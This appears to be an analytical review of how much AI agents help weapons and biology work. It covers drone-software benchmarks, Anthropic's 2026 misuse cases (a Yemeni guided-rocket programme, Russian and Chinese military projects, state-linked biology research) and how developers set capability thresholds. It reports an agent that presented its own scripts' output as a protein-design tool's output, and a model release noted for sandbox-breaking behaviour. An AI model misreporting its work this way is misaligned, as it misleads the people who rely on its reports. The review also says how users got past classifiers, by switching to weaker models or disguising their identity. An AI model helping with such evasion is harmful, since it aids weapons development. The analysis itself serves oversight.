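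On Holder's DroneBench, a separate project despite its name, Claude's success rate rose from 20% to 60% in three months. Holder had solved all the problems himself, most of them in an hour or two, and he estimates that Claude would have reached about 80% if it had followed METR's trend for tasks of that length. He attributes the shortfall to limited training data, since much drone-control code is secret. The tasks covered basic flight control and included no weapon.

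Holder is more cautious about uplift than his scores might suggest. He considers the field "not that hard" and thinks a sufficiently motivated person could have built such a system in 2022. If so, much of what an agent adds is speed. But Holder is an aerospace engineer and may underestimate how hard the work is for someone without his training.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests don't measure uplift directly, so they can't settle this disagreement. Settling it would require comparing the agents with people writing the same software without AI, or at least with an existing tool. The civilian study *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) made the second kind of comparison. An agent had 15 simulations in which to improve a stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open. It reduced the strain on the stent by a third, at a cost of $19 in model use, while an industrial optimisation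 program that started from the same design reduced it by about a tenth and then stopped improving. On a simpler problem, with fewer values to adjust than simulations available, a good conventional optimiser caught up with the agents. Without these comparisons, a reader could not tell whether a one-third reduction was impressive.

Evidence from human users is more limited. Holder cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which AI made untrained employees about twice as fast at tasks with robot dogs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airman explores whether novice coders can develop AI programs* describes a beginner who built a military application in three months, mostly through ordinary chat, but nobody attempted the same project without AI for comparison.

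High scores for writing flight software are also weak evidence of how well a model can fly a drone itself. *MissionBench* put 22 models in direct control of simulated drones, and even the best completed fewer than 35% of their missions. Andon Labs had models give a drone one movement command at a time. According to its post *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, the models were very bad at this, and the drone moved too slowly to follow anyone. Understanding Robots reports that even Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. An agent that writes a program avoids these delays because it reasons before the flight, and the finished program can run without it.

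### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic argues that its results are "a floor rather than a ceiling". A real user would have the internet, existing code to build on and perhaps a colleague to study the flight data. It says the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner, more research and real test flights could help correct. In the harder guidance settings, most failures came from a part of the job that a separate unit handles on some drones in the field. The models in the test had to do that part themselves.

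This is a good argument about the software stage if the human partner doesn't overrule correct work, as beginners often did in the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues. It is weaker as a claim about real drones. Anthropic concedes that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware", and that its camera images are far simpler than reality. A program that finds a clean shape against a plain background may lose it in glare, rain or shadow. Anthropic adds that the simulation was harder than reality in some ways, since vehicles are easier to camouflage in the simulation and real drones often have better cameras, but nobody has measured whether these differences cancel out.

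Outside a simulator, 12 launches could require 12 aircraft, and nobody could repeat the exact conditions for each model. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer whose autonomous drones are already in military use still tests them every day. Outlook Business' *Missile Development Meets Claude* reports that in one of the weapons programmes Anthropic detected, a group in Yemen ran simulations before launching a guided rocket, and the launch appeared to fail.

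The few published flights with AI-written software suggest that some of what works in simulation also works on real drones. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) demonstrated a drone control system written from scratch by AI. In *Project Pilot*, Fable 5's programs recognised and followed a person better on the real drone than the human-AI baseline did, but they also flew the drone into a wall that they had mistaken for a doorway. The simulated tests had predicted both results fairly well, since the only part Fable 5 had failed was building an accurate model of the office. This is encouraging for the use of simulated tests, but the evidence comes from a slow drone in a single office. Weather, speed and an opponent who interferes would make simulation less reliable.

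A reporter's experiment shows how much work remains after the software is finished. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes Matt Smith's attempt to build an autonomous drone with advice from four chatbots, using chalk in place of explosives. He had no engineering background, and the project took 11 months, according to *AI helped me build a killer drone* (Mother Jones, 2026). He got the onboard computer to recognise and track a moving object in a single day, but getting a drone to fly took months of assembly, several crashes and help from people he hired.

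On its first autonomous flight, the drone followed its route accurately and then fell to the ground because its program did not handle altitude properly. Smith blames the chatbots' poor grasp of physical reality, which seems to explain the problems he had during the months of wiring and assembly. But the error that destroyed the drone was in its program, and a few simulated flights might have exposed it. An agent with a simulator could therefore have helped him with this last failure while doing little about the earlier ones.

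How much the simulation scores matter therefore depends on who is using the agent. An organisation that already builds and flies drones can test a program the same day and send the results back to the agent, so the scores may well understate what it can achieve with the agent. For a beginner like Smith, the scores cover only the part of the project that took a day. Researchers could measure the difference with a harmless task, such as landing on a marked pad. They would give the same agent-written program to experienced drone builders and to beginners, then compare each group's real landings with the simulated ones.

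## What recorded weapons and biology cases show

Simulated tests measure what an agent can do, but not what people have tried to do with one. The fullest public record of such attempts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. All eleven involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so they don't indicate what people would do with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

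Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece together secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can read the questions, code and error messages from a project, sometimes while it is still under way, but it can't see the workshop or laboratory.

### A rocket programme in Yemen

The only case with a live weapons test involved a group in northern Yemen. Anthropic does not name the group, but according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context makes clear that it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The only launch Anthropic describes is of the guided rocket.

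The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Claude wrote and tuned the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight, prepared it for the flight computer and ran a flight simulation. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

The members ran several copies of Claude at once as a small engineering team, in which one copy wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. A reviewer can catch slips that the writer missed, but copies of the same model may share misunderstandings, so this is a weaker check than a simulation or a flight. Anthropic does not say how many faults the reviewing copy found.

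The group then fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude found the cause, or whether the fault was in the steering software or something else, such as a mechanical part.

The agent could change its program and rerun the simulation the same evening, but the next real test required another rocket. If building one takes weeks, cutting the diagnosis from three days to three hours barely shortens the time between tests, so the accuracy of the diagnosis matters more here than its speed.

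Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. However, banning its accounts did not erase all its progress, because the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. Programs that an agent writes can therefore still help a group after it loses access to the agent.

### Three other weapons projects

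Anthropic describes three more cases in which people used Claude to develop weapons software, one in Russia and two in China.

| Project | What Claude did | What the actors already had | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone swarm (Russia) | Wrote and tested software for coordinating the drones, recognising targets and steering | Programming skills, control boards, a simulator and rented computing power | Tests in simulation and code loaded onto real boards, with no reported flight |
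| Anti-torpedo system (China) | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages, criticised the drafts, and wrote parts of the control software | Probably a position in the Chinese defence industry | Documents meant to win a manufacturer's approval, and a plan for tests |
| Electronic warfare planner (China) | Wrote about 16 modules that model radar and jamming and rank targets | Links to military research institutions, and another AI model on an internal network | Twelve versions of the software, with simulated scenarios |

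The drone project got closest to a physical weapon. Its members tested their code on real control boards connected to a simulation, a method known as hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can reveal that a program is too slow for the small computer it will run on, which a simulation on a laptop wouldn't reveal. It doesn't show that a swarm will stay together in real wind or that its cameras will recognise anything through smoke.

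The members designed the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision, but Anthropic does not report that the drones could do this. In the drone tests Anthropic published with the report, no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged or trying to get away, although a skilled team working with an agent might do better than an agent alone.

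Anthropic believes this was a small freelance team, not a state body. The members claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other Russian funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work.

In the anti-torpedo project, Claude wrote a draft, the user told it to play a hostile expert reviewer, and the criticism went into the next draft. This resembles a design cycle, except that the feedback was a model's guess about how a reader would react. Such rounds can make a proposal clearer and more persuasive, but they do not show whether the system would stop a torpedo. Anthropic thinks the user gained mainly from faster paperwork, reviews and control software. Faster paperwork can still bring a sea test forward, because a defence programme has to certify a system before testing it at sea.

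The electronic warfare software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect, how well jamming would work, and which sites to suppress first. Partway through the project, the user changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The change is good evidence of the software's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the calculations were right. Checking them would require measurements from real radars, because twelve versions tested only against the software's own assumptions could all contain the same error. Anthropic similarly warns that its count of the weapons systems the user mentioned reflects the user's interests, not what the user achieved.

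The Yemeni and Russian groups both used Claude Code, and both got as far as real hardware. They already had hardware and needed software to run on it, while the anti-torpedo user needed documents. This difference in aims explains how far they got at least as well as the kind of AI they used, so these cases don't establish that agents take weapons projects further than chatbots do.

Anthropic says that in all of these cases the actors were working with hardware and firmware they already had and understood. These are therefore cases of expert uplift, and none of them shows a beginner getting from an idea to a weapon.

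### Parts, information and stolen designs

Weapons programmes also need components and information, and two cases concern those. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write to them. Claude and agents that control a web browser also collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and kept the records up to date, which would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of work.

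This case shows that obtaining materials, supposedly one of the physical obstacles that AI leaves in place, is partly office work, which agents do well. The agents could not force a supplier to sell or ensure that a shipment arrived, and Anthropic does not say whether the goods were delivered. For some orders, Anthropic also could not confirm that the final customer had any connection to defence.

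In the other case, a user in China spent dozens of sessions gathering public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, then had Claude help write briefings for senior officials. The user wanted to identify one component from incomplete clues. Claude could rank the possibilities by likelihood, but even a confident ranking could be wrong if the public sources were incomplete or inaccurate.

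AI help with cyber operations can also speed up a weapons programme, because a group that can steal a finished design needs less help to invent one. A Russian espionage group that relied heavily on AI agents stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

### Weeks of help, and a proposal in an hour

The biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company found no concrete instance of a scientist using Claude for clearly malicious purposes.

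Two of the cases differ sharply in how much work Claude did and how long it took. In the first, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped with the scientific literature, study design, the choice of experiments, data analysis and editing. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. The project was at a very early stage, though the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had virus samples.

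Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and consisted mainly of clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. Ideas and study design are not normally clerical work, so the estimate must depend on how good Claude's contributions were, and Anthropic gives no examples of them. Anthropic says the estimate is consistent with what it knows about these models, which cannot do expert-level biology. That argument is reasonable, but it means the case is not independent evidence that weak models give little uplift.

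In the second case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistical plan and fallback options. The applicant was a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. The classifiers did not block the work.

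The number of messages is a poor measure of uplift. Thousands of exchanges with weak models produced what Anthropic considers modest help, while one hour with a much stronger model produced a whole research plan. But the researchers and tasks also differed, so these cases don't show how much of the difference came from the model. Anthropic also doesn't say whether specialists found the plan sound, whether the laboratory got its grant, or whether anyone did the experiments.

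The speedup on one task can also exaggerate AI's effect on the whole project. Suppose a researcher would need 100 hours to write such an application alone, but with AI needs one hour to draft it and ten to check it. The writing is about nine times as fast, but if the whole project takes 6,000 hours, the 89 hours saved are about 1.5% of it. The draft would matter much more if the researcher could not have thought of the experiments alone, or if the laboratory used the saved time to start several more projects.

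Two further cases involved designing molecules on a computer. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a program that proposed improved versions of them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers mostly allowed this work because they are designed to keep beginners from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. These projects most resemble the design tasks on which agents score well, but Anthropic reports no laboratory results for either.

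The remaining case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic later found that the research had gone ahead anyway and that Claude had helped edit the written results. The researchers may have managed without AI or used another company's model, but Anthropic can't tell which from its records.

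### How Anthropic estimates uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast people worked, how much they took on and how far they got.

It introduced these measures for cyber operations, where they fit best because investigators can count the victims and time the theft. In one case, a criminal group collected login tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

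Even in cyber operations, such figures describe only what happened with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes an earlier campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80% to 90% of the work. If people would otherwise have done that work, the same staff could now run five to ten times as many operations. But the campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets. If the attackers were limited by finding ways into networks rather than by staff time, the gain in successful break-ins would be much smaller.

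Weapons development seldom produces anything investigators can count in this way, so Anthropic instead shows how far each project had progressed. For the Yemeni and Russian groups, it uses a standard engineering diagram that runs from breaking a system into parts to assembling and testing the whole. It also rates the Russian project by Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use).

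We can't tell from a project's stage how much of its progress was due to AI. Suppose three groups each write a guidance program in four months with an agent's help. Without AI, the first would have needed five months, the second a year, and the third would have given up. The agent made the first group 1.25 times as fast and the second three times as fast, and it made the third group's program possible. Yet all three groups could have the same readiness level and leave identical records on the AI company's servers.

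Anthropic says that the Yemeni group used Claude in place of human engineers. If the group could have found engineers, Claude mainly saved it time and wages, but if not, Claude may have made the guidance software possible. The Russian team started in mid-May and had code on real boards by the end of August at the latest, but nobody knows how long the same people would have taken with ordinary programming tools.

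The baseline also depends on which other models were available. The user who built the electronic warfare software had connected it to another AI model on an internal network, so they might still have had some AI help without Claude.

Unlike the controlled trials, Anthropic's cases include only people with AI. Its judgements are therefore expert estimates of a comparison that nobody made.

The company's records could support stronger estimates. Investigators could compare how quickly a group finished similar tasks before and after it adopted an agent, or check whether work stalled when Claude refused. A group probably depended on the help if it came back weeks later with the same problem unsolved, and probably did not if it came back two days later with a working solution, unless it had used another model in the meantime.

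### Selected cases that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. They can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often.

Anthropic chose the published cases from those it had already detected, so they are probably more serious than the average case it finds. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. People who hid their purpose well enough may never appear, so the most serious misuse may be missing.

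Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity, covering only users it had already linked to the institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company does not give exact numbers for either group.

Anthropic has studied cyber misuse more systematically, using 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in how well they coordinate their AI tools, and no longer in technical skill. A few striking cases are less likely to distort an analysis of hundreds of accounts, but this one covers only people whom Anthropic caught. No comparable public analysis exists for weapons or biology.

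Anthropic also sees only part of each project, and it acknowledges that its view of the Yemeni programme was limited. It often has no evidence about funders, facilities or results beyond what people tell Claude. Some people may exaggerate to impress a client, and others may make dangerous work sound harmless.

Readers can't check the cases from the published evidence. The conversations are private, and the biology institutions are unnamed, so outsiders can't look up their publications. Some of the cyber cases have outside support, such as Microsoft's own report on the hotel-network attacks that the Russian espionage group used. The weapons cases seem to have no independent confirmation, although Anthropic shared information about several of them with public- and private-sector partners, who may know more.

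The company also has a stake in how people read the report. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Frightening cases may suggest that its models are powerful and its investigators vigilant. But they also show that militias and military researchers got help from its product for months, which reflects badly on the company. It isn't obvious which way these incentives would bias the report, so the better remedy is to let independent investigators examine the records.

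### What outside experts made of the biology cases

Experts disagreed about how worrying the biology cases were. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky research on viruses, collects many of their comments in *Anthropic Park 2*. He quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who had seen no example of work that people could not have done without AI. Eloit added that AI makes the methods accessible to more people and could discover entirely new ways to make a virus more harmful.

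Eloit's first point means that the uplift is limited, but it isn't zero, because people can use AI to do possible work faster or more often. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also thought current chatbots had not fundamentally changed the threat from biological weapons, though he expected that AI models specialised in biology might.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would examine the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic had withheld most of this information to protect the scientists, so outsiders could not assess the work.

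Kristian Andersen, a virus researcher, considered the work basic research and worried that AI companies could decide for themselves which science is too dangerous and shut it down. Wain-Hobson strongly disagrees. The users in all five cases disguised who they were or bypassed Anthropic's controls, and he thinks conscientious scientists would not do that. This is a weak reason for suspicion, because scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude would have to break its rules to use Claude even for studying a harmless plant.

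Anthropic draws a more cautious conclusion from the cases than many of the headlines do. It considers them evidence that scientists linked to rival states persistently seek out American models for dual-use research, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases support this narrower claim much better because it concerns what people tried to do rather than how much the AI helped them.

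*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over a hundred national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years. They saw the main danger in AI helping less skilled people and states. Anthropic's biology cases involve trained scientists, so they aren't evidence for or against that fear. The controlled trials with beginners remain the better evidence on it.

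### Reports from other developers

Other AI companies have published very little comparable evidence. Anthropic said in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked the five biology projects voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist. Anthropic also published the cases voluntarily. A company that publishes nothing may have found nothing, not looked, or kept its findings private.

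According to a BBC article that Wain-Hobson cites, Google said that someone had tried to get its Gemini model to provide complete instructions for making biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, people rarely ask a model outright for such a weapon. Anthropic considers open malice a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because capable people can present the same work as medicine or basic science.

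The Google and Anthropic cases have opposite weaknesses as evidence. The person who asked Gemini for weapons instructions had a clear aim, but Wain-Hobson's summary does not mention whether they had any training or got useful help. The laboratory that used Opus 5 got a complete research plan and seems to have had the facilities to carry it out, but the published record does not show that it meant to harm anyone.

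## How developers decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict

Investigators find misuse only after people have had access to a model, but developers have to choose its safeguards before release, using whatever test results they have. To guide that choice, several of the largest developers have published capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it.

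Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a developer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. The developer can restrict a model only once tests show that it has crossed the threshold (an evidence-based rule), or restrict it unless tests rule that out (a precautionary rule).

### One inconclusive trial, two decisions

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at doubling beginners' success rate in a laboratory. The table applies both rules to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and to two invented results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

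| Success with AI relative to success without it | Evidence-based rule | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (2.5 to 6.4), invented | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62), the laboratory trial | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 1 time (0.6 to 1.7), invented | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

The rules disagree about the real trial because its interval includes 2, so a doubling is neither established nor ruled out.

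In a trial that small, with so few people succeeding, both rules would often be wrong. Under the precautionary rule, a developer would restrict a completely unhelpful model about four times in five. To have an 80% chance of clearing such a model, the developer would need about 460 people per arm, six times as many as the trial had. Under the evidence-based rule, the developer would fail about three times in four to restrict a model that quadruples the success rate.

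The rules also affect a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. Under the evidence-based rule, a small or careless test helps the developer avoid restrictions because it is unlikely to find danger. Under the precautionary rule, the developer can lift the restrictions only after a large and careful test, though it might instead accept them and stop testing.

A more flexible approach is to weigh the loss from restricting a harmless model against the loss from releasing a dangerous one. If the first loss is C and the second is D, restriction is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C / (C + D). If D is 99 times C, that threshold is 1%. The case for precaution is strongest for biological weapons, where the worst outcome could be a pandemic. Developers can only guess at the probability and the losses.

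### The decision on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and the new one was somewhat better. Several improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model across the threshold.

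Most of the biology evidence came from written questions, and some came from agentic tasks. The table shows examples of both. OpenAI ran the first two tests, and SecureBio ran the others.

| Test | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 350 questions | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures | 108 questions | Better than earlier models, but below the median expert's 42% |
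| Finding rare knowledge in the scientific literature | 10 questions | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 |
| Designing DNA fragments | Agentic | A perfect score in nearly every run |
| Getting past a control on access to pathogens | Agentic | Partly successful |
| Using a protein-design tool | Agentic | Could not install the tool, and presented output from its own scripts as the tool's |

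The gain on the literature questions is suggestive but uncertain. A model no better than o3 would get at least four of the ten right about 5% of the time. SecureBio also chose questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. On difficult virology questions that depended less on searching, the agent did no better than o3.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its answers to questions as close to expert level but found it weaker on agentic tasks, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete responses. The first product that OpenAI treated as High was an agent, but the decision is only weak evidence that acting through tools made it more dangerous. The agent's clearest advantage was in finding and combining information, which a chatbot with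 a good search tool can also do.

OpenAI's High rating was a precaution, though it is easy to mistake for a finding. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described the rating as a risk that the model could give novices meaningful assistance, and praised OpenAI for acting without proof. Fortune explained it less accurately as meaning that the model can give such assistance.

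Developers applied the same rule to other releases. OpenAI used nearly identical wording when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, according to its *System card*, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and new weapons, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons, called CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

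CB-2 covers novel weapons and has a more demanding test. The model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could take one from design to use without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to vetted partners. Following the precautionary rule, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and said it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

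This default reduces the need to find out how much beginners actually gain. Anthropic says that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about how much models help beginners. The default also means that "CB-1" no longer distinguishes one new Claude model from another.

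### Significant uplift below the threshold

According to the June system card, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross CB-2. A model can be very helpful without replacing a leading specialist, which CB-2 requires.

Suppose a well-funded team has a 20% chance of developing a new weapon with a leading specialist's help and a 2% chance without it. If an AI raises the 2% chance to 6%, it triples the team's chance of success. That is significant uplift, but the AI is still a poor substitute for the specialist.

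A test based on substitution can miss a large increase in risk when many teams each get a moderate amount of help. In the same example, if ten such teams exist and none has a specialist, the AI raises the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.6. That increase is twice what one team with a specialist would add, yet the model stays below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, among the changes since the previous report. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the new version covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce expertise and excludes other ways it could help. If CB-2 covered significant help, as CB-1 does, Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, would seem to meet the threshold.

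### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic got its strongest evidence for CB-2 from a harmless exercise in planning how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using language models. Three of the six teams had a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three outperformed every team with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

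This suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but six teams are too few to show it. If the specialists' training made no difference, teams without them would still take the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether the specialists would normally have won. The graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

Mythos 5 also did well at designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Its average scores exceeded those of at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test, and a comparison with people is usually more informative than one with other models. In another test, models received eight earlier attempts with their scores and had to improve on them. Mythos 5 did best on most measures, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that it can learn from results over a long project.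 That ability is central to agentic use, but the models also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, which may explain some of the improvement.

The evidence against Mythos 5 meeting the CB-2 threshold concerned its judgement more than its knowledge. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried out the plan anyway. It also underestimated how errors add up over many steps. In a trial where five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios, every plan had critical gaps.

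Such weaknesses could matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent may take many more steps before anyone notices the flaw. But a skilled user can catch some of them, and Anthropic expects better scaffolds and prompts to reduce others, including invented data and forgotten constraints. Anthropic could not test whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so the case both for and against CB-2 was incomplete.

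Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. It thought the model might already be able to replace leading experts in a few areas. For CB-1, the company had assumed that the model crossed the threshold unless strong evidence showed otherwise. The same rule would probably have put Mythos 5 over CB-2 too, so Anthropic's conclusion depended partly on which rule it chose.

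The choice had a limited effect on public access, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5's advanced biology capabilities anyway. The model's protection against theft is a more serious concern. Anthropic kept its existing security controls, and said that a highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting the capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the model. The well-resourced groups covered by CB-2 include those most able to do this. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising these attempts, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model.

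### Later models and a moving border

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about each major model since then.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but near the border |
| Opus 5 | July | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed |

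Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 only and was more hesitant in its judgement of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a more specific reason, which is that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of their biology exercises. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

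These estimates are useful only for comparing models on similar exercises. In the June rice exercise, the average estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, nearly five times the estimate for its successor. That gap probably reflects the different tasks and graders rather than a fivefold difference in helpfulness.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. For several automated tests, Anthropic had decided in advance what scores it would consider notable, and Mythos 5 passed a number of those thresholds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, it scored 0.56, and the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221. But Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mainly on experts' judgements of the model's creativity and strategy, and the system card gives no threshold for those, which is a serious gap.

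Without such a mark, a company can respond to each small improvement by pointing to the weaknesses that remain. Anthropic may still have judged correctly without one. Expert judgement can catch problems that a score misses, and a fixed score can become meaningless when models learn to do well on the test. But Anthropic could specify some results in advance, such as how many plans experts must find free of critical flaws.

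Outside scrutiny would also help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and the evaluation company Frontier Design tested the model before release. But outsiders would also need the reviewers' notes and the unpublished results to check the conclusion on CB-2. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has relied less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. These assessments can account for uplift below CB-2, but they are harder to check against a promise made in advance.

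### Whether to measure beginners or experts

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with limited training, and the large trials tested beginners, partly because beginners are easier to recruit. None of them has much experience, so random assignment also more easily produces similar groups. A doctoral student and a professor with twenty years in the laboratory may both count as experts, but they would perform very differently without AI.

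There are also far more beginners than experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would commit mass murder if able. That makes about 300 dangerous beginners and, on average, 0.2 dangerous experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to pose the same risk.

Critics of the focus on beginners argue that experts will get dangerous help from a model long before beginners do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If developers wait until beginners succeed in a trial, experts may already have had such help for years. Anthropic found some support for this argument in its chemistry tests, where Mythos 5 was more useful to people with more expertise. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent also thought it would particularly benefit graduate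 students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They warned that its errors could set less experienced people back by months.

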